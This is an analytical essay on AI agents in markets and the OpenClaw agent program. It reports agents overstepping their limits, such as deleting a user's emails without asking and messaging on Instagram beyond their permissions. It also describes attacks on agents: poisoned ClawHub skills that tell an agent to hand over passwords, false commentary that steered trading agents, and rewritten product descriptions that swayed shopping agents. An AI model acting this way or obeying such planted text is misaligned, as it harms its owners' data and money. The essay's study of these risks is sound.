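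In an appendix to their paper, Ross and colleagues divide each agent's leftover into three parts: one common to all agents on the same family of models, one common to every agent because they face the same circumstances, and one that is the agent's own. Mixing models reduces only the first part. In their simulated market, the agents started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times whatever model they used.

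We can put rough numbers on this using *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, which found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasters on the same model and 0.40 between those on different models. The difference, 0.28, is the part that mixing can reduce. If a large crowd divides equally among K models, its average correlation is 0.40 + 0.28/K:

| Models in equal use | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent agents |
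|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Very many | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Adding a second model achieves half of the possible reduction. Even with very many models, the crowd's average forecast would be only as reliable as that of two or three independent forecasters.

These figures come from yes-or-no forecasting questions, and Ross and colleagues never ran a market with a mixture of models. They also assume in their appendix that the behavior of different model families is unrelated, which doesn't fit well with their finding that capable models from different companies behave alike. If that finding holds, mixing the strongest models would help less than the appendix implies.

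### When acting alike improves prices

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in runs of 100 rounds. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average order. Prices became more accurate as AI agents replaced random traders.

The agents differed mainly in how strongly they responded to mispricing. Let λ (lambda) be the number of extra shares an agent orders for each dollar of gap between price and true value, and δ (delta) the number of dollars the price moves for each share in the average order. If nothing else affects the orders, each round multiplies the gap by (1 − δλ), so a larger λ closes the gap faster until δλ reaches 1. When agents made up the whole market, those on Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had a λ of 1.51 and left an average error of 1.33. Those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded more cautiously, with a λ of 1.15, and left an average error of 2.10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most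 capable of the three models tested and had the largest error, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The same formula shows how agents can do damage even when they all trade in the right direction. If δ is 0.2 and λ is 1.5, the gap shrinks by 30% each round. In a much less liquid market with a δ of 1.5, a gap of $10 becomes an overshoot of $12.50, then a gap of more than $15, and so on until the agents run out of cash or shares. Each agent's order would be reasonable if it were the only one trading. Ross and colleagues mention that agents made the simulated market less stable at its worst moments, although they improved its average accuracy.

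The agents also had an easier task than real investors, because the simulation gave them a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. The result shows that they use good information when they have it, but it doesn't show whether they could find it themselves.

### When the shared information is false

Ross and colleagues later added false comments that the agents' estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100. An agent that trusts the estimate will buy, but one that believes the comments will conclude that the share is worth only $92–96 and sell.

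When the comments were harmless market chatter, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the false comments, that share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a result, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

Much of this follows from the design, since agents that fully obeyed the comments would push the price to 20–23% below the true value. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the agents would believe the comments, and they largely did. The market had no well-informed traders to profit from buying the underpriced shares, as some investors probably would in a real market. The researchers ran each version only three times.

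The paper's title says that better models can create riskier systems, but the market experiments don't test this directly. All the agents in each market ran on the same model, so they would have been very similar whether that model was strong or weak. The evidence that stronger models are more alike comes only from the comparison across 64 scenarios. Sonnet was the strongest model tested and traded in the wrong direction most often, so we shouldn't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve, though stronger models released since may be better at recognising dubious commentary.

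Someone could also supply false commentary on purpose. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate another trader that followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders' orders followed their stated expectations more closely than people's do, so AI traders that share a false belief are more likely than people to all trade on it.

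### Agents that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee based their herding test on an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London. The agents ran on four models from 2024 and early 2025.

The traders buy and sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. She says what she would do if her signal were white and what she would do if it were blue. She is herding if she would buy in both cases and most earlier trades were purchases.

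In one version, everyone knows there is news about the asset. The market maker adjusts the price fully after each trade, so following the crowd never pays. In the other, the market maker isn't sure there is any news and adjusts the price more slowly, so following the crowd sometimes pays.

The agents followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The agents never herded in either version, and Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in only about 5–6% of decisions. The professionals more often declined to trade, whatever their signal.

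The agents' explanations suggest that most of them ignored the earlier trades. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But the earlier trades already made it about 92% likely that the asset was worth 100. Even after a blue signal, the asset's expected value was 83, so the agent should have bought whichever signal it received.

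Hansen and Lee also report that agents herd when guided to maximise profit, but this guidance told the agents when herding was the best choice. In the version where herding could pay, guided agents herded in 47% of decisions, although it would have paid in 82%. Their average profit was about 15 units per trade, compared with 3.8 for agents without the guidance. Agents told only to act as professional traders maximising their firm's profits didn't herd. A retail customer who tells an agent to make as much money as possible therefore wouldn't necessarily cause it to herd, though a newer model might work out for itself when herding pays.

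### Agents that followed it

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs and reached nearly the opposite result. They ran 168,480 agents on 13 models and gave each agent an invented background and musical taste. Each agent saw the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose without knowing what others had recommended, while others could see how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents on the same model.

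Seeing these counts changed every model's recommendations. On average, the songs' shares of recommendations shifted from the independent choices about nine times as far as in an earlier experiment with people. When the list also put the most popular songs first, the shift was about four times as large as with people. In that version, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The comparison with people is loose, because the people downloaded songs while the agents only read titles and lyrics.

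Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what the agents knew besides other agents' choices. Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal of known accuracy and a simple calculation to perform. An agent choosing among 48 song titles knows almost nothing about the songs' quality, so a count of other agents' recommendations is useful. A trading agent that must choose among hundreds of small companies, and can see a list of the most popular stocks, may be more like the song-choosing agent.

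More capable models were less influenced by the counts, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was in order of popularity. Ross and colleagues, by contrast, found that similarity increased with capability. As models improve, their agents may copy one another less but independently make more of the same choices.

### Wrong together without copying

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because agents can ignore one another and still make the same mistake. In the version of the herding experiment where the price adjusted slowly, agents on three of the four models always bought when their signal was white and sold when it was blue. Their trades differed only because the researchers gave them separate signals.

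Suppose 100 agents follow this rule and the asset is worth 100. If each gets its own signal, about 70 buy and 30 sell, so they push the price in the right direction. If all 100 read the same news article and interpret it the same way, they effectively share one signal, and there is a 30% chance that they all sell. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that using AI to interpret information could make traders' signals more alike in this way.

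One of their variations shows how a shared model can cause such an error. The agents did well when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the researchers swapped the colours and explained this clearly, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were unaffected. Share-price displays in mainland China use red for rises, so an agent could encounter this colour scheme in practice.

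Neither the herding experiment nor the song experiment put agents under the pressure of a falling market. Nagaraj and Lee show in a mathematical model that if agents defer to one another more under stress, their behaviour becomes correlated even without a shared shock.

Evidence from real trading would help show which kind of herding matters more. There are standard measures of herding, such as whether a group's purchases of a stock are more one-sided than chance would produce, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied them to live trading by AI agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, found no studies of how large numbers of agents together affect a market.

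### When everyone has the best model

A good model can also stop being an advantage when others use it too. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this with the Minority Game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win.

Suppose 100 drivers' agents choose between two roads. The weaker agents choose road A 60% of the time. The stronger ones notice this and choose road B 80% of the time. With ten strong agents, road B is usually quieter and they do well. With 25, the two roads are equally busy on average. With more than 25, the strong agents crowd road B and do worse than the weak ones. In general, the advantage disappears when the strong agents' share of the crowd reaches

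2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

Here ε (epsilon) is how far the weaker agents lean beyond an even split, and q is the probability that a strong agent chooses the opposite side. In the example, ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8.

Chong and colleagues tested 11 agents, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage, but the advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the weaker ones. The same pattern appeared when agents shared a simple rule that ignored the other players, so the Pro agents may have lost because they acted alike, without predicting what the weaker agents would do. This was a small pilot with only one pair of models.

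Agents could act less alike by choosing at random some of the time. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number to use for this, but few choices followed the number, and the advantage didn't return. Language models may generally be poor at choosing differently from one another. In games that Ballestero and colleagues designed to reward different choices, two copies of a model made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

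### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading programs can also settle into similar behaviour because it is profitable. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs earned more than competition would normally allow, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

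They did this in two ways. In one, each program traded cautiously on its private information as long as the price suggested that the others were doing the same. If the price moved too much, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable for any program to abandon the cautious approach. In the other, programs gave up on aggressive strategies that lost money early on, even if those strategies would have been profitable in the long run. Either way, prices reflected less information and the market became less liquid.

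These programs are not language models, and a retail customer's agent doesn't usually retrain itself on the results of its trades. Professional firms are more likely to use such programs, and if they do, retail customers could be among those who lose money from the reduced competition. Hansen and Lee distinguish collusion from herding because colluding traders coordinate strategically and herding traders don't. In later simulations by Dou and colleagues, learning traders sometimes rode price bubbles together. At other times they failed to coordinate, which kept prices steadier.

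### What shopping agents buy

Shopping agents provide an example of similar behavior when purchases don't raise the price. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents built on three models to buy something suitable for a typical person, and shuffled the products between trials.

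Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products, and they never bought some brands of stapler. Their favourites also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The instructions gave no personal preferences, which probably increased the concentration, but many people's real requests may be just as vague.

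A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents chose it. We can use the effects that Allouah and colleagues estimated to calculate how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. An agent with no position bias would choose each position 12.5% of the time. For the last column, we assume that a third of shoppers use each model.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Equal mix |
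|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| Bottom row, all four | 23% | 26% | 41% | 30% |

The mix spreads purchases more evenly within the top row, because each model tends to pick different columns. It doesn't increase purchases from the bottom row much, because all three models tend to pick it less often. Ross and colleagues' appendix describes the same limit, that mixing models reduces the tendencies particular to each model but not those they share.

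The shop's own labels shifted all three models' choices in the same direction. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance of choosing a product from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly, to 8–9%. A platform could therefore redirect purchases by agents on all three models at once by awarding a single badge.

People also favour the top of a page and respond to badges. Allouah and colleagues didn't run the experiment with human shoppers, so they can't say whether agents concentrate demand more than people do. The agents generally made sensible choices, favouring lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. But for Claude and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much to a seller as halving its price.

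Asking the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when they received a plain list of products without a web page or pictures. But telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, so a customer who states what she wants can make the agents' choices somewhat less similar.

Sellers can exploit agents with predictable habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three-quarters of cases the rewrite had no statistically significant effect, but in the rest the product's share of purchases rose substantially, by up to 23.6 percentage points. A January 2026 follow-up, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, models a market in which a product's position affects agents' choices roughly eight to ten times as much as differences in quality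 and price. It takes that figure from earlier experiments, including Allouah and colleagues', so it isn't new evidence that the bias is that large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage of the top row was much smaller than with the other two models.

A model update can change what many agents buy at the same time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the shopping agents' purchases shifted substantially between products, and the agents went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. If many shoppers had relied on that model, some sellers would have lost customers without changing their products or prices.

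## Brokerage accounts run by AI agents in 2026

The agents in the laboratory studies traded with pretend money, but Robinhood's customers have let AI agents trade with real money since May 2026. According to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on an earnings call that by late October customers held more than $250 million in accounts set aside for agent trading. That sum is tiny beside the US stock market, but it could move a small company's share price if many agents bought its shares at once.

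### How an outside agent places an order

When Robinhood (2026) launched the first version of Agentic Trading on 27 May, customers had to supply their own AI agent. Two common choices were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are both coding tools. The customer links her agent to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes as an open standard for connecting agents to outside apps. She then opens an agentic account, separate from her main brokerage account, and moves money into it.

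Suppose a customer puts $1,000 into the account and asks the agent to buy $200 of Ford shares. The agent might use one of Robinhood's tools to check how much cash the account has, another to get the current share price and a third to place the order. Robinhood carries out each request and sends back the result. The order then shows up in an activity feed, and the customer gets a notification.

In this first version, the customer's instructions to her agent determined whether she approved a trade beforehand. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without her approval.

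The separate account is probably the strongest protection, because it works even when the agent misunderstands an instruction and nobody is watching. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought, so a customer who hadn't borrowed money couldn't lose more than she had put in. The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so a customer may now be able to lose more than the account holds.

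### From developers to everyone

Robinhood didn't intend the May version for non-experts. Its finance chief, Shiv Verma, told an investor conference that the version was for developers and people already used to AI, not novice investors, according to the financial news site Barchart. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to learn from early adopters who brought their own tools.

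Four months later, the company announced Robinhood Agents for anyone, "regardless of their familiarity with AI". Tenev said on the October earnings call that customers could now trade through an agent inside the app, though the agent's features were still at an early stage. Robinhood had also made its connection for outside agents available on Legend, its trading platform for more active customers.

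| Feature | Outside agent, as launched in May | Robinhood Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Intended customer | Developers and early adopters | Anyone |
| Underlying model | Whichever the customer's agent uses | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Opus 4.8 |
| Who builds the agent around the model | The customer or another company | Robinhood |
| Setting up | The customer links the agent through MCP | The customer names the agent, opens an account and picks a model |
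| Approval of each trade | Depends on the customer's instructions to the agent | On unless the customer turns it off |

Roberts (2026), who watched a demonstration, describes the three models in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. Luna, the cheapest, is free until the end of 2026. For the others, customers pay according to how much text the model reads and writes.

The add-on packages, which Robinhood calls "Agent Apps", come from 11 outside companies. After a free month, most cost between $5 and $10 a month, and one for finding options trades costs $30. One package tracks trading by members of Congress. Another, the ChatterFlow Viral Stocks Detector, looks for stocks that people are starting to discuss on social media.

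Robinhood has also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly. A customer could have her agent check the market every morning and trade under certain conditions, or look for opportunities overnight. At the end of October, the product's main web page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops as coming soon.

### What the usage figures show

Mazzilli reports in *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* that customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July. By late September the total had grown to more than 150,000, still only about 0.5% of Robinhood's 29 million customers. That total counts people who managed to connect an outside agent, so it is weak evidence of how novices will use the version in the app.

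The average agentic account is small, at about $1,700 ($250 million divided by 150,000 accounts). The true average in October was probably lower, since more customers had presumably opened accounts by then. Together, the accounts held about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform. The average doesn't show how the money is distributed, and a few wealthy customers could hold most of it while thousands of accounts sit empty.

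Robinhood also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. These uses aren't necessarily trades, though Roberts describes the agents as "transacting" that often. In the Ford example, the agent used three tools to place one order. An agent that checks a share price every minute uses a tool 1,440 times a day without buying anything. About 21,000 such agents, or 14% of the accounts, would account for all 30 million uses.

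The most useful figures for judging the risk would be the number of orders, the share that customers approved, and the share placed by agents on each model. The totals for accounts, money and tool uses don't show any of these. When approvals are on, the customer takes advice from AI and makes the final decision, but when they are off, the agent trades alone. The same product therefore covers two situations that researchers have had to study separately.

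### What could make the agents trade alike

The free model gives customers a reason to choose the same one, especially customers with small accounts. To estimate how much this matters, suppose that 80% of agents run on Luna and 10% on each of the other two models. With the last section's figures from yes-or-no forecasts (0.68 between errors on the same model, 0.40 on different ones), the average correlation would be

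0.40 + 0.28 × (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.58

If customers divided equally among the three models, it would be 0.49. So the free offer would make the agents more alike, though they would be quite alike even without it. Trading errors may behave differently, however.

Agents in the app also start with the same data, because Robinhood gives them all access to dozens of market sources. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a document for employees who tested the product before its release, lists what the test version could look up. The sources include stock lists that Robinhood compiled, which could steer agents much as the Top Mover list steered customers.

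Some add-ons also interpret the data. Market Interpreter, for example, combines options data, sentiment and company finances into a single reading and explains it. Two agents that run on different models could still reach the same conclusion if both rely on that explanation. ChatterFlow could also send agents to stocks that people are already discussing, which could feed a loop like the one behind GameStop's rise.

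Timing may matter most. Suppose 10,000 agents decide at 9:30 a.m. to buy the same stock. If owners must approve each order, they see the requests at different times. If they all approve, with responses spread evenly over three hours, about 56 orders reach the market each minute. Without approvals, all 10,000 could arrive in the first minute. The test version let agents run tasks as often as every minute, or whenever market conditions met a rule the user had set. If thousands of customers tell their agents to sell after a 5% fall, those sales could cause another fall.

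Robinhood already offers overnight trading in hundreds of stocks and funds on weekdays and plans to add weekends. Fewer people trade at those hours, so the same number of orders would usually move a price further, and the agents' owners would be less likely to notice.

Several things can make the agents behave less alike. Customers have different goals and write their own instructions. The test version also kept a memory of each user's holdings and past conversations, which influenced what the agent did later. Two agents that began with identical settings could behave differently after a few months, particularly if one owner wants income for retirement and the other likes to bet on biotechnology companies. The difference would be smaller if both owners copied their instructions from the same video.

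Customers at different brokers could still have similar agents. Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect outside agents. An agent running on a Claude model could behave the same way at any of them. Robinhood was the only broker offering built-in agents to a very large number of non-technical customers in September, but Roberts expects the others to follow.

### Could they move prices yet?

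The $250 million in agentic accounts is less than the about $340 million that an average e-mail from Felices y Forrados moved into or out of Chilean shares. American share trading is also far larger than Chile's. Even if every agent sold everything on the same morning, the effect on the share price of a company as large as Apple would be hard to detect.

Agents' orders could be large relative to normal trading in a small company's shares. For example, if a company's shares cost $3 and 300,000 of them normally trade each day, daily trading is worth $900,000. If 12,500 agents each tried to buy $200 of those shares, their orders would total $2.5 million, or nearly three days' normal trading, and would use only 1% of the money in agentic accounts. The laboratory results can't be used to estimate the probability that 12,500 agents would choose the same small company.

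Nobody appears to have measured herding in live trading by AI agents yet, and outside researchers would struggle to do so without the counts of shareholders that Robinhood used to publish. Robinhood itself could measure it much more easily. According to the testing terms, it logged every prompt, answer and action. If it keeps similar records for customers, it could count how many agents bought a stock in the same minute and check whether the price later fell back.

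### The case for access

Supporters see these agents as a way to give ordinary investors what professionals already have. Tenev says Robinhood is offering "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". On the earnings call, he said that a free, stable and prosperous society depends on many people owning assets. An agent can read company reports all night for a working parent, who can tell it what she wants in ordinary English.

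Giving agents official access to brokerage accounts may also be safer. Before May, people who wanted an agent to trade for them had to rely on what Robinhood calls "workarounds or unofficial APIs", connections that a broker hasn't approved. An agent with a customer's password might be able to reach all her savings, whereas an official connection limits it to one account and keeps a record of its orders. If a broker refused to deal with agents, its keenest customers might return to the riskier methods.

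The comparison with hedge funds is less convincing. A fund makes money partly by knowing or doing something that other traders don't, but any customer can buy the same data package for $10 a month. Sharing a strong model can also erase its advantage, as it did in Chong and colleagues' small experiment. A $30 monthly subscription also costs about 21% of a $1,700 account each year, and a $10 one costs 7%. Few investors of any kind earn enough extra to cover those fees.

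Baldinger's study provides better evidence of a benefit. People who took AI advice moved towards index funds, though they still made their own trades. An agent that buys an index fund every payday might help its owner just as much. It's much less clear that a novice would benefit from an agent that trades options unsupervised.

### Whose agent is it?

Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect, and that customers assume all risk for the agents' orders. This is a reasonable starting point for the May version, because the customer chose the agent, perhaps wrote some of its code, and gave it instructions without Robinhood's involvement. But Robinhood's support staff can review what an agent was asked and what it did.

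The argument is weaker for an agent inside the app, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer and which one is free. It also builds the tools, sets the defaults and approves the add-ons. The disclaimer on its product page is written for third-party agents, even though the page mainly advertises Robinhood's own.

The testing terms call the in-app agent a "first-party experience" powered by another company's model, which during the test was Anthropic's. Robinhood supplies the tools, memory and interface, but disclaims responsibility for the agent's answers on the grounds that the model generates them. The tester accepts responsibility for the strategy and every resulting trade. These terms covered employees using an unfinished product, and the terms for customers may differ.

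Under one of the clauses, testers who let the agent trade alone accepted that they might not see information a broker normally displays before a trade, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". Another makes testers fully responsible if the agent's orders amount to market manipulation, even if they never intended it. A non-expert may not know what manipulative trading looks like, so she could hardly be expected to spot it in her agent's orders.

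Under the testing terms, pausing the agent stops new orders but doesn't cancel any that Robinhood has already received. Someone who wakes up to find her agent buying the wrong stock would have to deal with those orders separately.

Robinhood told Roberts that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion is much like one who asks the internet or a friend. But a friend usually has no access to the customer's brokerage account and wasn't chosen by the broker. Robinhood also earns more when customers trade more, so it has a financial interest in agents trading often.

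Robinhood has a point about the model, which it didn't train and whose answers it can't all inspect before customers see them. If Robinhood were responsible for every mistake, it might withdraw the product or restrict it to a few simple tasks. It would be fairer to hold each company responsible for what it controls. Robinhood should be responsible for a tool that reports the wrong share price or a default that makes every agent trade at 9:30. It has a better excuse when a model misreads a company report in a way nobody had seen before.

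### What US brokers owe their customers

A broker's legal duty to a customer depends largely on whether the agent makes a recommendation. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires a broker that recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer to act in the customer's best interest. This duty doesn't apply if the customer makes her own choice and the broker only carries it out.

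Regulators faced a similar question when people began trading online. In 2001, FINRA's predecessor gave examples of tools that did and didn't make recommendations. A tool makes a recommendation if it asks about a customer's finances and goals and then lists particular securities for her to buy, but a search tool that sorts stocks by criteria she has chosen generally doesn't.

By that standard, an agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock is carrying out an order. If the customer instead asks what to do with her $1,700, and the agent studies her portfolio and names a stock, its answer looks a lot like a recommendation. The 2001 examples concern what a broker's tool gives the customer, and they would have much less effect if Robinhood could avoid them by saying that the suggestion came from OpenAI's model.

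An agent that trades without approval also raises the question of whether Robinhood has unlimited discretion over the customer's account. A broker with such discretion generally has to register as an investment adviser, which brings a continuing duty to the customer. Robinhood can argue that the customer's instructions limit what the agent may do. That argument is strong if the instruction is "buy $50 of this index fund every Friday" but weak if it is "look for opportunities overnight".

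If an AI agent makes recommendations, the broker can't use a disclaimer to avoid its duty under Regulation Best Interest, because federal securities law voids contract terms that waive a broker's obligations under it. In the GameStop cases, by contrast, Robinhood's customer contract helped it defeat claims under state law. Customers might still find the duty hard to enforce themselves, because Regulation Best Interest gave them no new right to sue. Enforcement would fall mainly to the SEC and FINRA.

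In a 2024 notice about generative AI, FINRA told brokers that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In December 2025 it warned them that AI agents may go beyond what their users intended and that the agents' reasoning can be hard to trace. Both the notice and the warning were mainly about AI that firms use themselves. An outside agent belongs to the customer, but it would be odd to treat an agent that a broker builds and offers in its own app as the customer's too.

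Brokers have some duties even when the customer's own agent makes every decision. The SEC's market access rule requires a broker that sends orders to an exchange to have controls against orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed set financial limits. Those controls might catch an agent that tries to buy 20,000 shares instead of 20, but they would probably let through a $200 order even if many other agents were placing the same one.

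In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that came closer to regulating the design of the agents. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to look for conflicts of interest in the technology they used to guide investors' behaviour, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. Critics said the definition of this technology was so broad it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

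If the rule had been in force, Robinhood might have had to show that its agents didn't encourage customers to trade too often or buy add-ons they didn't need. But the rule wouldn't have done much about herding, because an agent with no conflict of interest can still pick the same stock as 12,000 others.

House Democrats including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman raised herding with the SEC in a letter dated 23 June 2026, three months before Robinhood announced its in-app agents. They also asked about brokers' duties and whether developers of AI models could be liable. A developer whose model runs agents at several brokers may be the only company able to see the same trade building up at all of them. But in Robinhood's employee test, Anthropic could use the data only to provide the service, and a similar contract for customers might prevent it from checking for such patterns.

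Existing duties don't address herding well because a broker owes them to each customer separately. In the example of the $3 stock, a $200 purchase might be suitable for each of the 12,500 customers, given her savings and risk tolerance. Robinhood could meet its duty to every one of them, and their combined purchases could still drive up the price and leave them with losses when it fell.

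## OpenClaw and the question of who answers for an agent

Every trading agent at Robinhood belongs to a named customer, to whom the broker owes certain legal duties. OpenClaw, a free program for running an AI agent on your own computer, has no register of its users. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. In late January 2026, after a post on a technology news site, people installed it millions of times within days, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI.

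The owner sends requests through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and the agent carries them out using the owner's files, e-mail, calendar and other accounts. The agent needs a language model, which can run on the owner's computer or on the servers of a company that charges for its use. The default models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but owners could choose others.

### Agents that strangers could reach

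OpenClaw started as a hobbyists' tool, but students and office workers soon began using it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes how an ordinary request can go wrong. A user asks the agent to organise her old e-mails. The agent classes many of them as expired and deletes them without asking, and she notices too late to stop it.

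Other failures came from how people set up OpenClaw. Its control panel is meant to be reachable only from the owner's computer, but many owners left it open to the internet. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of open panels on 25 January 2026. The researcher could read the passwords to connected apps and give the agents orders.

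Later counts were higher. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* reports more than 1,800 exposed installations, but this is an AI-written entry in an incident database, not the OECD's official view. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports from late March of about 500,000 installations visible from the internet, more than 30,000 of them with serious security risks. The counts used different definitions, so they can't show how fast the problem grew. An installation visible from the internet can also have a good password.

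*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses that OpenClaw users reported. The largest group, 35.3%, concerned access, including weak passwords, permissive defaults and agents that went beyond their permissions. One user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found it sending messages on Instagram too. Another 18.4% involved private data becoming visible to the wrong people. These figures exclude problems that users didn't notice.

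Default settings were probably a large part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues cite a test in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the servers that connect agents to outside apps through the Model Context Protocol. Their most common problem was that they let anyone connect without identifying themselves, mostly because the standard templates made this the simplest way to set up a server. Making those templates safer would be the easiest remedy.

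OpenClaw has since become easier to install and, in some ways, safer. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, let new users start sooner by postponing the complicated settings. It also added a sealed-off area for running untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits finished an audit that confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical. The project fixed all the flaws it could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

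### Harmful add-ons

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are mostly written instructions for a particular task, sometimes with code attached. Users share them through a public directory called ClawHub. MITRE found that a skill runs with all the agent's privileges, so a harmful one can get the owner's passwords just by instructing the agent to hand them over.

In January researchers demonstrated the danger by uploading a poisoned skill, which was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. They had also exploited a weakness in the directory to make the skill look more trustworthy, so the count may not represent 4,000 real users. Criminals were soon uploading malicious skills too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported in June that the latest finds included two programs that steal data from Macs. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI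 skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing AI skills and later added password-stealing code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though not necessarily from OpenClaw users.

A non-expert who sees that a skill has passed one automatic scan has learned little about whether it's safe. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which three scanners looked for dangerous skills among 67,453 submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills that were flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% by all three. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things, and some of the flags will be false alarms.

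Zheng and colleagues report that China's national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, issued an alert about serious security risks in OpenClaw. Agencies from several countries, including Australia's cyber security centre, later published joint guidance that treated autonomous agent programs as a critical route for attacks in 2026.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose 100,000 people each install an agent, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake that exposes it to attackers. About 1,000 agents will be exposed, almost always between 900 and 1,100. Suppose instead that everyone keeps the same default setting, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that exposes every agent. The expected number of exposed agents is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

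In the second case, the correlation is 1, which is higher than the laboratory studies found even for forecasters on the same model. The cause is also different. Two OpenClaw agents can run on different models, do unrelated jobs and disagree about everything, yet share a flaw because their owners downloaded the same program. Spreading users across several models would therefore not remove the flaw.

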